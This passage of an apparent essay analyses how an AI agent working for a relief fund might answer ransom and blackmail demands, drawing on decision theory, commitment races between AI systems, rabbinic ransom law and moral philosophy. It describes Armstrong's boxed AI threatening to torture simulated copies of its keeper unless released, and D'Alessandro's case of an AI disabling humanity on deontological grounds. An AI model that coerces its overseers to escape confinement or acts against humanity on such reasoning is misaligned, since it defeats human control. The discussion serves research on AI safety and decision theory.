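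Soares and Fallenstein argue that an AI able to rewrite itself would only partly correct this. In their variant, the researcher copies the AI's original code and makes a prediction from that copy before the AI has a chance to rewrite itself. A causal agent sees no benefit in rewriting itself to refuse, because nothing it does now can affect the old copy. If the researcher releases the virus anyway, an AI that has bound itself to refuse loses $150 million instead of $100 million. On one way of modelling the case, the causal agent would pay $49 million to avoid the rewrite. A kidnapper who had an early version of the relief fund's model would be in the same position as the researcher.

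Evidential decision theory, the main rival to causal theory, does no better. It tells an agent to choose the act it would be most pleased to learn it had chosen. An evidential agent pays the mechanical blackmailer, and it also pays people who threaten nothing. In another of Yudkowsky and Soares's cases, a homeowner has heard a rumour of termites that would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and perfect predictor writes to her only if either there are no termites and she will pay him $1,000, or there are termites and she will not pay. Once she has the letter, paying would prove that the house has no termites, so an evidential agent pays, even though the money has no effect on the termites. A theory that resists extortion therefore has to treat a blackmailer's prediction as depending on the agent's choice without treating termites the same way.

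### Gauthier's defence of sticking to a policy

The philosopher David Gauthier thought that an agent that always picks the act with the best effects has misunderstood its own reasons. *Assure and Threaten* (Gauthier 1994) begins with two farmers whose crops ripen a week apart. Each would do better if they harvested together. But the farmer whose crops ripen first is about to sell his farm and move to Florida, so once his neighbour has helped him, helping in return would be work with no benefit to him. If he considers only the effects of each act, he will not do it. The neighbour knows this and does not help, so both harvest alone.

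The first farmer would gain from sincerely assuring his neighbour of help, but he cannot do so if he believes he will have no reason to keep his word. Gauthier's solution is to judge ways of deliberating rather than single acts, and to count everything that a way of deliberating makes possible. A farmer whose way of deliberating lets him keep such assurances gets help with his harvest. Keeping his word then leaves him better off than if he had never given it, so Gauthier concludes that keeping it is rational.

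Threats fit this account less easily. An agent has to keep an assurance when it has worked, but has to carry out a threat only when it has failed, and doing so then leaves the agent worse off than if it had never made the threat. Gauthier had earlier defended carrying out failed threats in order to deter, but here he withdrew that defence for a weaker one. He argued that carrying out a failed threat can be rational as part of a policy, if the agent is still better off than if it had never adopted the policy. His example is a firm that retaliates whenever a competitor cuts prices.

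A promise to refuse ransoms resembles a threat in this respect, because the fund has to carry it out only when the promise has failed to deter someone. Refusing to ransom this hostage adds 3 to the harm, and each kidnapping the policy prevents reduces it by 2. By Gauthier's test, the agent should keep refusing if the policy prevents more than three kidnappings for every two hostages it leaves unransomed. This is the break-even ratio of 2.5 in another form.

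The test also limits how large a threat an agent can rationally commit to refusing. Gauthier held that nobody can rationally adopt a policy that includes an "apocalyptic" threat, one whose failure would lose more than the whole policy could ever gain. Suppose a kidnapper threatens a thousand people and asks for the same ransom of 1. Refusing brings a loss of 5,000 and paying a loss of 1,001, so the policy would need to prevent about 2,000 ordinary kidnappings to make up the difference. A fund that could not expect to prevent that many could not sincerely promise to refuse, so its policy, like the fixed penalty, would fail against a large enough threat.

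Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, replied that it can be rational to acquire a disposition and irrational to act on it. In his example, two people live on a desert island and can read each other's intentions. One regularly threatens to set off a bomb, hoping to make the other his slave. The other stays free by making himself someone who ignores threats. Then, in a momentary lapse, the first man threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut. Rescuers have just landed, so handing over the coconut would not lead to slavery. On Gauthier's view, if the disposition has saved the second man's life before, he may have to act on it and die. Parfit thought this absurd, and held that anyone who can drop such a disposition at that point should do so.

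Another of Parfit's cases, adapted from Schelling, involves a third-party threat. A robber says he will start killing a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane, and the robber, seeing that threats no longer work on him, has good reason to leave. While drugged, the man burns his own manuscripts and beats his children. Parfit thinks that taking the drug was rational, but that this does not make the man's behaviour under it rational.

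A developer deciding what to build can accept both arguments, because Parfit agrees that being a threat-ignorer can be worth it. The disagreement matters once the agent can revise its own policy. Kidnappers who believe that the relief fund's agent thinks as Parfit did will expect it to drop the policy as soon as they take a hostage, so the policy will not deter them. The developer must either prevent the agent from revising its policy or build an agent that will not want to revise it.

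### Functional decision theory

Yudkowsky and Soares propose the second course. In functional decision theory, an agent chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure everywhere anyone runs or predicts it. They compare this to two working calculators on opposite sides of the world. If one gave a different answer to 6288 + 1048, the other would too, although neither affects the other. Likewise, a blackmailer's accurate model of the agent would reach the same decision as the agent.

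On receiving the blackmailer's letter, the agent compares two possibilities.

1. If its procedure results in paying, the blackmailer will have predicted payment and sent the letter, and the agent loses $1,000.
2. If its procedure results in refusing, she will have predicted refusal and sent nothing, and the agent loses nothing.

The agent refuses even after receiving the letter. It doesn't need to have promised this beforehand, because it acts the way it would have committed to acting.

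The agent refuses only if the blackmailer rarely mistakes a refuser for a payer. If this happens 0.09 percent of the time, refusing costs $900 on average, less than the $1,000 payment. Above 0.1 percent, the agent pays. (The paper gives 0.011 percent as an error rate at which the agent pays, apparently a slip for 0.11.) This is the same break-even calculation as before. Refusing here costs a thousand times as much as paying, so it is worthwhile only if payers receive more than a thousand letters for every one that a refuser receives. The relief fund's ratio is 2.5, so its agent should refuse as long as kidnappers target a known refuser less than 40 percent as often as a payer.

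The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz refereed the paper for a journal and later published his objections in *On Functional Decision Theory*. He imagines someone who can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, with no chance that anything similar will happen again. Schwarz calls it insane to refuse on the ground that refusers seldom get blackmailed, because this person is already being blackmailed and "not being blackmailed isn't on the table." He concedes that neither side can prove its verdict from premises the other accepts.

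The two sides measure success differently. Among agents that have already received a threat, those that give in do better. Over a lifetime, an agent that is known to refuse may do better because it receives fewer threats. Schwarz accepts that an engineer should care about lifetime success, but says that which agents do better depends on the environment, since someone might reward agents that follow causal decision theory and punish those that follow functional decision theory.

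He also suggests another design, a causal agent with enough pride or vengefulness to prefer ruin to giving in. This agent refuses because of what it wants, like the AI in Miller and colleagues' story, which gave itself an enormous dislike of yielding to blackmail. The design is harder to use for a relief fund, whose agent would have to care more about not giving in than about the hostage's life. Schwarz says he would build an agent that cares what happens to others, because caring leads agents to cooperate. In a kidnapping, however, that concern makes the agent pay the ransom.

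### What the theory leaves unproved

Some of this can be proved. Given the blackmailer's error rate and the assumption that her prediction depends on the agent's procedure, we can calculate which choice loses less on average. Soares and Fallenstein also argue that an agent that chooses a whole policy, meaning a rule for how to respond to anything it might observe, can always do as well as one that decides case by case, because deciding case by case is itself one of the available policies. Agents that choose whole policies this way are called updateless because they choose without first taking their observations into account.

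Yudkowsky and Soares assume that the agent starts with a correct map of what depends on its decision procedure, and they describe finding such a map as perhaps the largest unsolved problem in the theory. The mechanical blackmail problem supplies this map, but an agent reading a real ransom note would have to judge whether the kidnapper had predicted its answer, guessed it from what other relief funds do, or not considered it.

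To make this comparison, an agent that will refuse has to consider what would happen if its procedure resulted in paying, even though that is mathematically impossible. Schwarz points out that in ordinary mathematics anything follows from a false assumption, so the agent could conclude that paying would lead to any result. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that they have no general way to handle such suppositions.

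They conjecture that functional agents do at least as well as any others in all "fair" problems, where the outcome depends only on what the agent does and not on how it decides, but they have no formal definition of fairness. Schwarz offers a case in which their agents do worse. A man is deciding whether to have children, which he knows would make him miserable, and believes that his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If the theory advised against having children, the man would probably not exist, so he follows the theory, has children and is miserable. A causal agent in his place would have no children and avoid that misery.

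The relief fund's developer does not need most of this theory. The causal programmer and Schwarz's engineer would both build an agent that refuses, provided kidnappers can recognise it and the break-even ratio favours refusal. Functional decision theory adds a reason why such an agent might keep refusing even if nothing forces it to.

### Paying some of the time

An agent can also discourage threats while sometimes giving in to them. Yudkowsky described a way to do this in a serial novel, using the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and if the other rejects the proposal, both get nothing. The blog post *Probabilistic Negotiation* restates the idea with $10 to divide.

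Suppose the responder thinks $5 each is fair. Rejecting every lower offer gives the proposer a reason to offer $5, but it leaves the responder with nothing whenever someone offers less. Yudkowsky's responder instead accepts some low offers at random. If the proposer would keep K dollars, the responder accepts with probability slightly below 5/K, so the proposer expects slightly less than $5 from making the offer.

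| Offer to the responder | Proposer keeps | Responder accepts with probability just under | Responder's average gain just under |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4 | $6 | 5/6 (83%) | $3.33 |
| $3 | $7 | 5/7 (71%) | $2.14 |
| $1 | $9 | 5/9 (56%) | $0.56 |

The responder lowers the probability a little further as the offer gets worse, so that a greedier proposer does worse than a less greedy one. The post's author tried something similar at work. He told his boss he would certainly stay if he got the highest performance rating, stay with 90 percent probability if he got an average one, and stay with 50 percent probability if he was put on an improvement plan. He got an average rating, rolled a ten-sided die and stayed.

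In 2024 Mikhail Samin extended the method to threats, using the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each hopes that the other will swerve. In his version a crash costs each driver 100, and a driver who keeps going while the other swerves gains 5. Tossing a coin to decide who swerves would be worth 2 to each, which Samin takes as the fair result. If the other driver has committed himself to keep going, the agent swerves with a probability p that leaves him with less than 2:

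5p − 100(1 − p) < 2, so p < 102/105, or about 97 percent.

The agent crashes about 3 percent of the time instead of every time, and the other driver would still have done better by tossing the coin.

In general, if a threatener gains G when his threat works and loses C when it fails, both compared with making no threat, the agent must give in with a probability below C/(G + C) to deter him. Samin's driver would gain 3 or lose 102, so the agent can nearly always give in and still deter him. A kidnapper usually risks much less. If taking a hostage costs him 0.2 whether or not the fund pays, and the ransom is 1, he gains 0.8 when the fund pays and loses 0.2 when it refuses, so the fund must pay less than 20 percent of the time.

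| Kidnapper's cost (ransom of 1) | Fund pays just under | Average harm per kidnapping | Harm if the fund always refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 80% | 2.6 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 3.5 | 5 |
| 0.2 | 20% | 4.4 | 5 |
| 0.02 | 2% | 4.94 | 5 |

Where kidnappers have little to lose, the method is therefore close to flat refusal, and most hostages go unransomed. The police can change this by catching more kidnappers. In the version of Selten's game in which the kidnapper demands 50, has a 20 percent chance of capture and loses 100 if captured, the fund could pay up to half the time without making kidnapping profitable. If the chance of capture were 40 percent, the fund could pay every time, because the kidnapper would expect to keep 30 of the ransom and lose 40 in punishment.

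All this assumes that the fund knows the kidnapper's costs and gains. Samin advises an agent that knows nothing about them to refuse, and an agent that knows a little to give in only at a rate it is sure will not encourage threats. If the fund pays 19 percent of the time because it believes a kidnapping costs 0.2, anyone who can carry one out for 0.1 makes an average profit of 0.09. If a kidnapper gains from a refusal, for instance through publicity, no probability of payment is low enough to deter him.

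Kidnappers must also know the probability of payment. A fund that pays 19 percent of the time and faces ten kidnappings has a 29 percent chance of paying at least three ransoms, which would look to an outsider like a rate of 30 percent or more. Publishing the policy helps only if people believe the fund follows it, so the fund would need a random draw that others could check afterwards.

The agent must also make only one draw for each kidnapping. If it drew again every time it received a message, a kidnapper who repeated his demand five times would have a 65 percent chance of getting paid. An AI agent with no memory of earlier messages could easily make this mistake.

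### Kidnappers who commit themselves too

Researchers including Jesse Clifton and Anthony DiGiovanni object that if a target has reason to refuse whatever the threatener does, the threatener has the same kind of reason to threaten whatever the target does. A commenter on *Probabilistic Negotiation* describes a specific case, in which a proposer hears the responder's probabilities and answers that he fixed his offer before he knew whom he would be playing.

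Suppose a kidnapper can take hostages either from everyone or only from relief funds that he expects to pay him. The fund can either refuse every kidnapper or pay only those who would take hostages even if they expected it to refuse.

| | Fund refuses everyone | Fund pays kidnappers it cannot deter |
|---|---|---|
| **Kidnapper takes hostages regardless** | Kidnapper loses 0.2, fund loses 5 | Kidnapper gains 0.8, fund loses 2 |
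| **Kidnapper targets only those who will pay him** | No kidnapping | No kidnapping |

Two of these outcomes are stable, meaning neither side can do better by changing its own choice alone. In one, the fund refuses everyone and the kidnapper stays away. In the other, the kidnapper takes hostages regardless and the fund pays. If each side commits in the hope of getting its preferred outcome, the kidnapper takes a hostage and the fund refuses to pay.

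Samin replies that an agent should respond to the demand and ignore how the threatener came to make it, so that a kidnapper gains nothing by committing himself. But a kidnapper can also ignore how the fund came to refuse. DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, argues that even when an agent is updateless, it still benefits from making its decision depend less on the other side's. He thinks intelligent agents will probably avoid catastrophic conflict, but he does not think these arguments show it.

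Practical differences between the fund and the kidnapper may decide which outcome occurs. The fund loses 5 in a standoff and the kidnapper only 0.2, so he can endure more of them. But someone who kidnaps for money cannot keep losing it indefinitely, and the fund can publish its policy before most future kidnappers have chosen a target. Several funds threatened by the same people can also refuse together. These advantages help the fund more against criminal gangs than against another AI system that can rewrite its own code and prove that it has done so.

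### Commitment races and disputes about fairness

If the side that commits first wins, both sides have a reason to hurry. *The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes agents that choose only by expected consequences, ignoring how their options came about, as both "bullies" and "cowards". They threaten anyone likely to give in, and they give in to credible threats unless their reputation matters enough to stop them. Such an agent can gain a great deal by committing before it learns what the other has done. "First" here depends on what each agent knows rather than on clock time, because a commitment cannot influence an agent that has not yet learned of it.

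Agents risk committing themselves before they have thought enough. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each decide early to punish anyone who bullies them, but have slightly different ideas of what counts as bullying. One system's standard is the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other's is the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained. When the systems meet years later, their commitments lock them into war.

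Suppose two agents have 10 units to divide and the second can use at most 5. Under the Nash solution, each gets 5. Under the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, each gets two-thirds of the most it could use, so the first gets 6.67 and the second 3.33. If each agent commits to the solution that gives it more, they demand 11.67 units between them and each regards the other as an extortionist.

Probabilistic concession reduces the damage. If the second agent thinks 5 each is fair and the first insists on 6.67 for itself, the second can accept with a probability just under 5/6.67, or 75 percent. They then agree about three times in four, and the first agent gains nothing by exaggerating what it thinks is fair. In the remaining cases both get nothing, although neither meant to exploit the other.

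Kokotajlo considers the objection that threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people today. He answers that AI systems could make more drastic commitments by altering their own code, could prove more easily that they had done so, and might be harder to retaliate against. He does not claim to be sure the problem is serious.

Yudkowsky expects superintelligent systems to be clever enough to avoid such races. Martín Soto's *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024) and the discussion beneath it dispute this. Soto accepts that such systems will probably solve many problems that look impossible to people, but he has seen no convincing argument that they will arrive at compatible ideas of fairness. He suspects that updateless agents may do worse on average in complicated settings, because they hold on to their initial beliefs and so fail to coordinate. Neither side has a proof,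 so a developer whose agent will deal with other AI systems takes a risk by fixing a detailed standard of fairness early, even if an early commitment to refuse kidnappers is sensible.

### Threats that look like natural dangers

Refusal has no effect on a river, so a kidnapper might try to appear just as unresponsive. He could leave an automatic system to collect the ransom, or send a messenger with no authority to bargain. Critics of threat-resistant decision theories have illustrated this problem with a boulder rolling towards a car. Any sensible driver swerves, but if agents give way to whatever refusal can't influence, people who want something from them have a reason to make themselves unresponsive too.

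Samin answers by asking why the boulder is there. If it is rolling because someone expected drivers to swerve, the agent should treat it as a threat. If nobody's expectations played a part, the agent should get out of the way. The same test applies to mechanical blackmail, where nobody can reason with the program once it is running, but the blackmailer started it only because she expected payment.

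The answer is sound in principle, but it requires the agent to know where a danger came from, and mistakes can do serious harm. In the earlier example, refusing reduced the relief fund's kidnappings from 20 a year to 5, and the annual harm from 40 to 25. Suppose the fund also faces some dangers that occur regardless of its policy, and mistakes them for threats. Each causes a harm of 5 if the fund refuses and 2 if it pays. Five of these a year raise the total annual harm to 50 under either policy, which cancels the whole benefit of refusing.

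## Moral arguments about refusing when someone else will be hurt

A policy of refusing ransoms can reduce total harm and still lead to a particular hostage's death. In the earlier example, refusal cut kidnappings of the relief fund's aid workers from 20 a year to 5 and annual harm from 40 to 25. But each of the five still kidnapped had a 50 percent chance of dying instead of 10 percent, and may never have agreed to the policy. Whether the fund may let these workers suffer to spare possible future victims is a moral question, and rabbis were debating a version of it well over a thousand years ago.

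### The ransom of captives in Jewish law

Jewish law treats ransoming captives as an exceptionally important duty. The Tur, a medieval law code, ranks no commandment above it and allows a community to sell even the wood and stone it has bought for a synagogue to raise a ransom (*Tur, Yoreh Deah 252*, Sefaria).

The Mishnah, a collection of rabbinic law from about 200 CE, forbids communities to ransom captives for more than their value, "for the betterment of the world" (Gittin 4:6). Most readers take "value" to mean the price the captive would fetch in a slave market.

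The Talmud, which records later rabbis' discussions of the Mishnah, considers two reasons for the limit. Large ransoms might impoverish the community, or they might encourage kidnappers to take more captives. My Jewish Learning's *Gittin 45* explains why the reason matters in the case of Levi bar Darga, a rich father who ransomed his daughter for 13,000 gold dinars. If the limit is meant to protect the community's money, he did nothing wrong, because he spent his own, but if it is meant to discourage kidnappers, his payment did as much damage as one from communal funds. The rabbis first take the story as evidence that the limit protects the community's money, but a rabbi named Abaye asks how anyone knows that the sages approved of what Levi did, and the Talmud leaves the question open.

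*The Ransom Cap* (Dewan, 2026) describes how later authorities disagreed about the reason for the limit. Rashi and the Rosh thought it protected communal funds, so they let a man ransom himself for any sum. Ramban and Rashba thought it was there to discourage kidnappers, so they applied it to private money too. The Shulchan Arukh, a later code, gives discouraging kidnappers as the reason but still allows a man to ransom himself "at any price" (translated in Sefaria's *The Mitzvah of Pidyon Sh'vuyim*).

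Dewan argues that this exemption puts the rich in danger, because kidnappers will look for people who can pay for themselves. The relief fund has the same problem if it refuses to pay but lets families do so, because kidnappers then have a reason to choose aid workers with wealthy parents.

Dewan also offers a reason for setting the limit at market value. Suppose a kidnapper could sell a captive for 10. A ransom of 10 frees her without making kidnapping more profitable, while a ransom of 15 gives him an extra 5 and attracts other kidnappers. If he has nobody to sell her to, any ransom is extra profit, and in Dewan's model the best policy is to pay nothing. The relief fund's kidnapper usually cannot sell his hostage, so the Mishnah's compromise is of little use to the fund.

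The rabbis also disagreed about captives whose lives were in danger. The Tosafot, a set of medieval commentaries on the Talmud, allow a community to pay more than the limit to ransom them. They discuss this alongside a story, reproduced on Sefaria, about a rabbi who vowed not to leave a prison in Rome until he had ransomed a Jewish child there, whatever the price. Ramban rejected the exception, arguing that every captive's life is in danger, so the exception would abolish the rule. The fund would have the same problem if it promised to refuse except when a hostage might die.

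The same passage of the Mishnah forbids helping captives escape. One explanation is that kidnappers would treat future captives more harshly. Rabban Shimon ben Gamliel thought that they would take revenge on the captives left behind. His reason doesn't apply if there is only one captive, so he would allow people to help her escape. Under the first explanation, helping her is still forbidden, to protect future captives.

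### Judging the payment or the policy

Consequentialists hold that only results ultimately matter. An act consequentialist judges each act by its own results, including its effects on later kidnappings. Like the causal agent described earlier, she refuses to pay when paying would encourage enough further kidnappings. She needs no special principle about blackmail and gives the present hostage no more weight than a future one.

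Public arguments against ransom often hold that paying does more harm than refusing. Moen, discussing a Danish family held by Somali pirates, wrote that the human toll of refusing was high but the harm from paying was greater. The World Economic Forum's *Should governments ever pay ransoms?* (2014) argues that resources should be used to save the most lives and that ransoms probably lead to more deaths than they prevent.

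These arguments depend on facts that may be hard to establish. Howdle (2021), in *The Poland-Belarus Border Crisis*, points out that kidnappers may not know a hostage's nationality, or her government's policy, when they seize her. He also considers migrants whom Belarus had pushed towards the Polish border and trapped in a freezing forest. Letting them into Poland would help them, but would also reward Belarus for using them to put pressure on the European Union. Howdle says that for a consequentialist, the right choice depends on whether giving way would encourage more such crises and so more suffering overall, which is far from obvious.

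A rule consequentialist judges the policy instead, and holds that an act is right if it follows a rule whose adoption has the best results. Williams (1973), in *Utilitarianism: For and Against*, notes that the value of having a rule differs from the value of the acts that obey it. In the ransom case, for example, the fund adds to the harm each time it obeys its rule and refuses to pay for a hostage, and all of the benefit comes from the kidnappings that do not happen.

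The two approaches disagree when a payment would stay secret. An act consequentialist then pays, as a causal agent would. A rule consequentialist can answer that "refuse, except in secret" is a different rule with different results. Kidnappers who knew of it would simply promise to keep quiet. (Functional decision theory supports refusal here for a similar reason.)

An act consequentialist might announce that she never pays ransoms while planning to pay them secretly. Williams criticises the utilitarian J. J. C. Smart's account of praise and blame on related grounds, because the practice it describes works only if most people do not know what it really is. This is a poor plan for an AI agent, whatever its ethics, because a kidnapper with access to the model can simulate a secret kidnapping as often as he likes and discover that the agent pays.

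### Hostages who never agreed to the policy

Many people think a hostage who is already in danger has a stronger claim to help than people who might be in danger next year. MercatorNet's *Is it ethical to pay ransoms?* observes that governments spend millions rescuing a lone sailor, partly because refusing to save an identified person would put a price on her life. Refusing a ransom looks similar from the hostage's point of view, although it is meant to protect other people. Williams also thought it an open question how much it matters that the people at risk are "actual, and there" rather than hypothetical or future.

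One way to justify the policy to the hostage is to show that it was in her interest before anyone knew whom kidnappers would take, but this is harder than it looks. Suppose the fund has 1,000 staff.

| Yearly figures | Fund pays | Fund refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Staff whom kidnappers take | 20 | 5 |
| Staff whom kidnappers kill, on average | 2 | 2.5 |
| Deaths that the ransom money would have prevented | 2 | 0 |
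| Total deaths | 4 | 2.5 |

Refusal saves lives overall, but it raises an aid worker's own chance of dying from 2 in 1,000 to 2.5 in 1,000. The lives saved are those of people who receive food and medicine bought with money that would have gone to ransoms. She might still accept the policy because it makes her much less likely to spend months in captivity, or because she cares about the people it saves. But the fund cannot tell her that refusal makes her less likely to die unless it prevents more than four in five kidnappings.

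A hostage can also consent to others refusing the demand. Rabbi Meir of Rothenburg, the Maharam, is said to have forbidden his community to pay an enormous ransom for him, so that kidnappers would not start seizing scholars. Dewan notes that historians question the story. If it is true, his community could refuse to pay without overriding the hostage's wishes.

The fund can ask its staff to accept the policy when they join, but a kidnapper can instead seize a villager and send the fund the demand. The villager has not agreed to the policy and may never have heard of the fund. An AI agent that deals with the public will often face threats against people who, like the villager, never agreed to its policy.

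### Who is responsible after a refusal

In Williams's best-known example, a botanist called Jim arrives in a South American town where soldiers are about to shoot twenty randomly chosen captives to discourage protest. The captain offers Jim, as a guest's privilege, the chance to shoot one captive himself, in which case the other nineteen will go free. If Jim declines, a soldier called Pedro will shoot all twenty as planned. The captives beg Jim to accept.

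A utilitarian, meaning a consequentialist who counts only well-being, thinks it is obvious that Jim should shoot. Williams thought this was probably the right answer but not an obvious one. He objected to the idea, which he called negative responsibility, that Jim is as responsible for what he fails to prevent as for what he does. Williams argued that Jim's refusal would not make Pedro shoot, and that the captain would be lying if he told Jim, "you leave me with no alternative".

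Williams adds that other people's aims can determine a utilitarian's decisions "to an indeterminately great extent". A kidnapper exploits this dependence on other people's aims to control a harm-preventing agent.

However, by the definition used here, the captain makes Jim an offer, not a threat. The captives would have died if Jim had never come, so refusing cannot discourage the captain from taking them. Williams also dismisses the idea that Jim's choice would set an important precedent. Refusing would therefore leave the captives to die without deterring anyone.

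*Gewirth on Absolute Rights* (Pomona College, 2022) explains Alan Gewirth's 1981 case of Abrams, in which terrorists threaten to destroy a city unless Abrams tortures his mother to death. Gewirth held that Abrams must refuse and that the terrorists alone would be responsible for the deaths in the city. Under his principle of the intervening action, a person is not responsible for a harm if someone else, knowing the circumstances, intervenes and causes it intentionally or recklessly.

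Green (2007), in *Gewirth's absolutism*, tests the principle by supposing that the terrorists demand only Abrams's hat. They would still be the ones to destroy the city, so the principle would clear Abrams of responsibility if he kept the hat, which seems wrong. One could restrict the principle to cases where meeting the demand would violate someone's rights, but Green asks why it should be trusted there if it gives the wrong answer elsewhere.

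The principle also does not settle whether to pay a ransom, because it excuses paying as well as refusing. If the fund pays and the kidnapper uses the money to take another hostage, he again acts knowingly and intentionally, so the fund is not responsible for that kidnapping, just as it would not be responsible for the present hostage's death if it refused.

*Kidnapped*, an article in the *Journal of Applied Philosophy*, takes a stricter view, concluding that it is wrong for a state to pay a ransom unless it can offset its contribution to the injustices the money funds. It argues that the state's duty to protect its citizens from murder gives it an obligation to pay, and that this obligation is outweighed by complicity in those injustices, though not by the risk of encouraging more kidnappings. A relief fund might try to offset the state's contribution by protecting people whom the kidnappers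 attack, but it would be hard to know how much protection was enough.

In *What Pedro could do*, Woodard (2007) suggests that act utilitarians overlook Pedro's agency rather than Jim's. The same applies to a kidnapper, who can still release the hostage after a refusal. In Selten's model, it is in his interest to do so. An agent that refuses should therefore keep talking to him and help the police.

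### Demands for money and demands to do harm

Jim and Abrams would have to hurt someone themselves, while the relief fund would only have to hand over money. Deontology, or constraint-based ethics, treats these cases differently because it regards doing harm as harder to justify than allowing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* describes Warren Quinn's version of this view, on which a person's right not to be harmed is much harder to override than her right to be helped.

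James Rachels challenged the distinction with two cases. Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath. Jones plans to drown his own cousin the same way, but finds the boy already unconscious under the water and lets him die. Rachels thought the two men behaved equally badly. Quinn could accept that, because his claim is about what it takes to justify an act. Neither man had any justification, and an unjustified failure to help can be as bad as an unjustified killing.

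If the relief fund refuses to pay, it fails to prevent a death, and a constraint against doing harm does not settle whether that is justified. If the kidnapper instead orders the agent to cut off a hospital patient's oxygen, the constraint requires it to refuse. A consequentialist would often, but not always, refuse too. The table uses the fund's original figures and counts the patient's death as 10.

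| Demand | Hostages | Harm if the agent refuses | Harm if it complies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay a ransom of 1 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| Kill a patient | 1 | 5 | 11 |
| Kill a patient | 20 | 100 | 30 |

An act consequentialist who ignored later effects would kill the patient to help twenty hostages, but obeying that order has worse later effects than paying a ransom. A kidnapper who can get only money from the agent is limited to what the fund holds, whereas one who can make it kill can use it against anyone within its reach, including people he could not have hurt himself. He can also come back with the same hostages and another order. If the agent obeys, the patient's death is certain, while the threat may be a bluff or the hostages may not exist.

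A rule against killing on demand is also easier to follow than a policy against giving in to extorters. To apply that policy, the agent has to tell a threat from an offer or a warning, which means knowing what would have happened without the demand. It can refuse to kill without knowing this. However, it would also refuse Jim's captain, and all twenty captives would die. A developer might reasonably accept that, since real opportunities to save nineteen people by killing one are rare and a stranger can easily make one up.

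The case for refusing to pay depends mostly on how many kidnappings refusal prevents, whereas there are moral reasons to refuse to kill even if refusing prevents none.

### Why constraints do not make an AI system safe

D'Alessandro (2024), in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, argues that giving an AI system constraint-based ethics is not a good general defence. He distinguishes a morally aligned AI, whose behaviour follows plausible moral rules, from a safe one, which does not unduly harm or endanger people. An AI can be either without being the other, and he thinks developers should put safety first where catastrophic harm is possible.

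Many modern deontologists hold that the reasons against causing harm are much stronger than the reasons for providing benefits, but not infinitely stronger. D'Alessandro shows how this leads to a dangerous conclusion. Having a child causes all the pain in that child's life as well as the pleasure. If causing pain counts as harm, and harm is permissible only when the benefits are far greater, then having children is wrong unless life is far more good than bad. A powerful AI that accepted this argument might try to persuade people to stop having children. It might even disable humanity to avoid being used to create vast numbers of new people.

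His examples concern human extinction, but the same moral theories affect how an agent responds to extortion. If an agent may kill one person to save a million, an extorter can make it kill by threatening a million. A large enough threat could overcome this threshold, just as it could overcome the fund's fixed penalty for paying.

Other deontologists deny that numbers add up in this way, so on their view a million deaths are no worse than one. An extorter could not put more pressure on an agent that held this view by taking more hostages. But D'Alessandro points out that under some of these theories, the agent should toss a coin to decide between saving a few people and saving many. Even if the coin were weighted by the number of people at stake, there would be a one-in-three chance of human extinction when the alternative was losing half the population.

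Adding absolute prohibitions creates other problems. Almost any act has some chance of causing serious harm, so an agent that had to avoid every such chance could do almost nothing. The developer could permit acts whose probability of being safe is above some threshold, but the threshold would be arbitrary. The agent also needs a way to choose between two prohibited acts, such as one that kills a thousand people and one that kills everyone. D'Alessandro concludes only that no easy addition makes an arbitrary moral theory safe, not that moral rules are useless. A narrow ban on killing for an extorter avoids some of these difficulties, because refusing is nearly always possible, but the agent must still decide how to respond to demands for money.

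### Hostages that cost nothing to create

In a thought experiment by the researcher Stuart Armstrong, an AI confined to a computer makes a hostage threat without having to find and capture anyone, as a kidnapper normally would. It tells its keeper that it is running a million conscious copies of him and will torture them unless he lets it out. It adds that each copy is having the same conversation, so he is probably a copy himself.

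Leaving aside the puzzle about who the keeper is, this is a kidnapping in which the kidnapper can create hostages by simulating people. An AI that cared only about paperclips would be unmoved, but one that gave simulated people the same weight as anyone else could be extorted without limit. The kidnapper may not need to simulate anyone, since claiming to have done so can be enough, as in Pascal's mugging.

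Suppose someone tells the relief agent that he holds N simulated people, and the agent thinks there is a probability p that they exist and can suffer. With the original figures, it will pay up to

N × p × (q − r)L = 4Np.

If p is one in a million, a claim to hold a million people is worth a ransom of up to 4. A claim to hold a trillion people is just as easy to make and is worth up to 4 million.

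The agent could give simulated people no weight at all. That would remove the threat to harm them, but if they can suffer, the agent would also ignore real suffering and might cause it. An extorter could still invent biological hostages in a place the agent cannot check. Capping how much any number of victims can count would stop the ransom from growing, but the agent would then be indifferent to how far a real disaster exceeded the cap.

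A better answer to unsupported claims is for the agent to become more sceptical as the claimed number of people grows, since hardly anyone who claims to hold a trillion people could do it. If the probability p falls in inverse proportion to the number N, to one in a million for a million people and one in a trillion for a trillion, the agent never pays more than 4. This does not help against a threatener who can prove that he has the computers and the simulations, because p would then be high.

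The argument for refusal is unusually strong when the threatener creates simulated people to use as hostages. He creates them only because he expects the agent to give in, so if he knows that it will refuse, he has no reason to create them. The agent can almost never give in to spare them, because creating hostages takes him so little effort that even a small chance of success would make the threat worthwhile. The agent can still give simulated people full weight when it decides how to treat them itself, or whether to protect them from a power cut.

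When this deterrence works, the hostages are never created, so nobody suffers for the sake of future victims. If the threatener creates them anyway, out of cruelty or to show that he is serious, there may be a million of them, each as real as the aid worker.

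## Do concessions lead to more kidnapping? Country comparisons and statistical studies

With its original figures, the relief fund should refuse to pay ransoms only if paying would attract more than 2.5 times as many kidnappings. Researchers have looked for such an effect in two main ways. Some compare countries that pay ransoms with countries that refuse, and have found little sign that refusing protects a country's own citizens. Others track kidnappings over time, and have mostly found an increase after kidnappers get what they want.

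### How the US policy began

The United States adopted its no-concessions policy without first studying whether it would deter anyone. *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?* (Jenkins, 2018) traces the policy to a series of attacks on diplomats. Jenkins had begun studying these attacks in 1972 at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, at the State Department's request.

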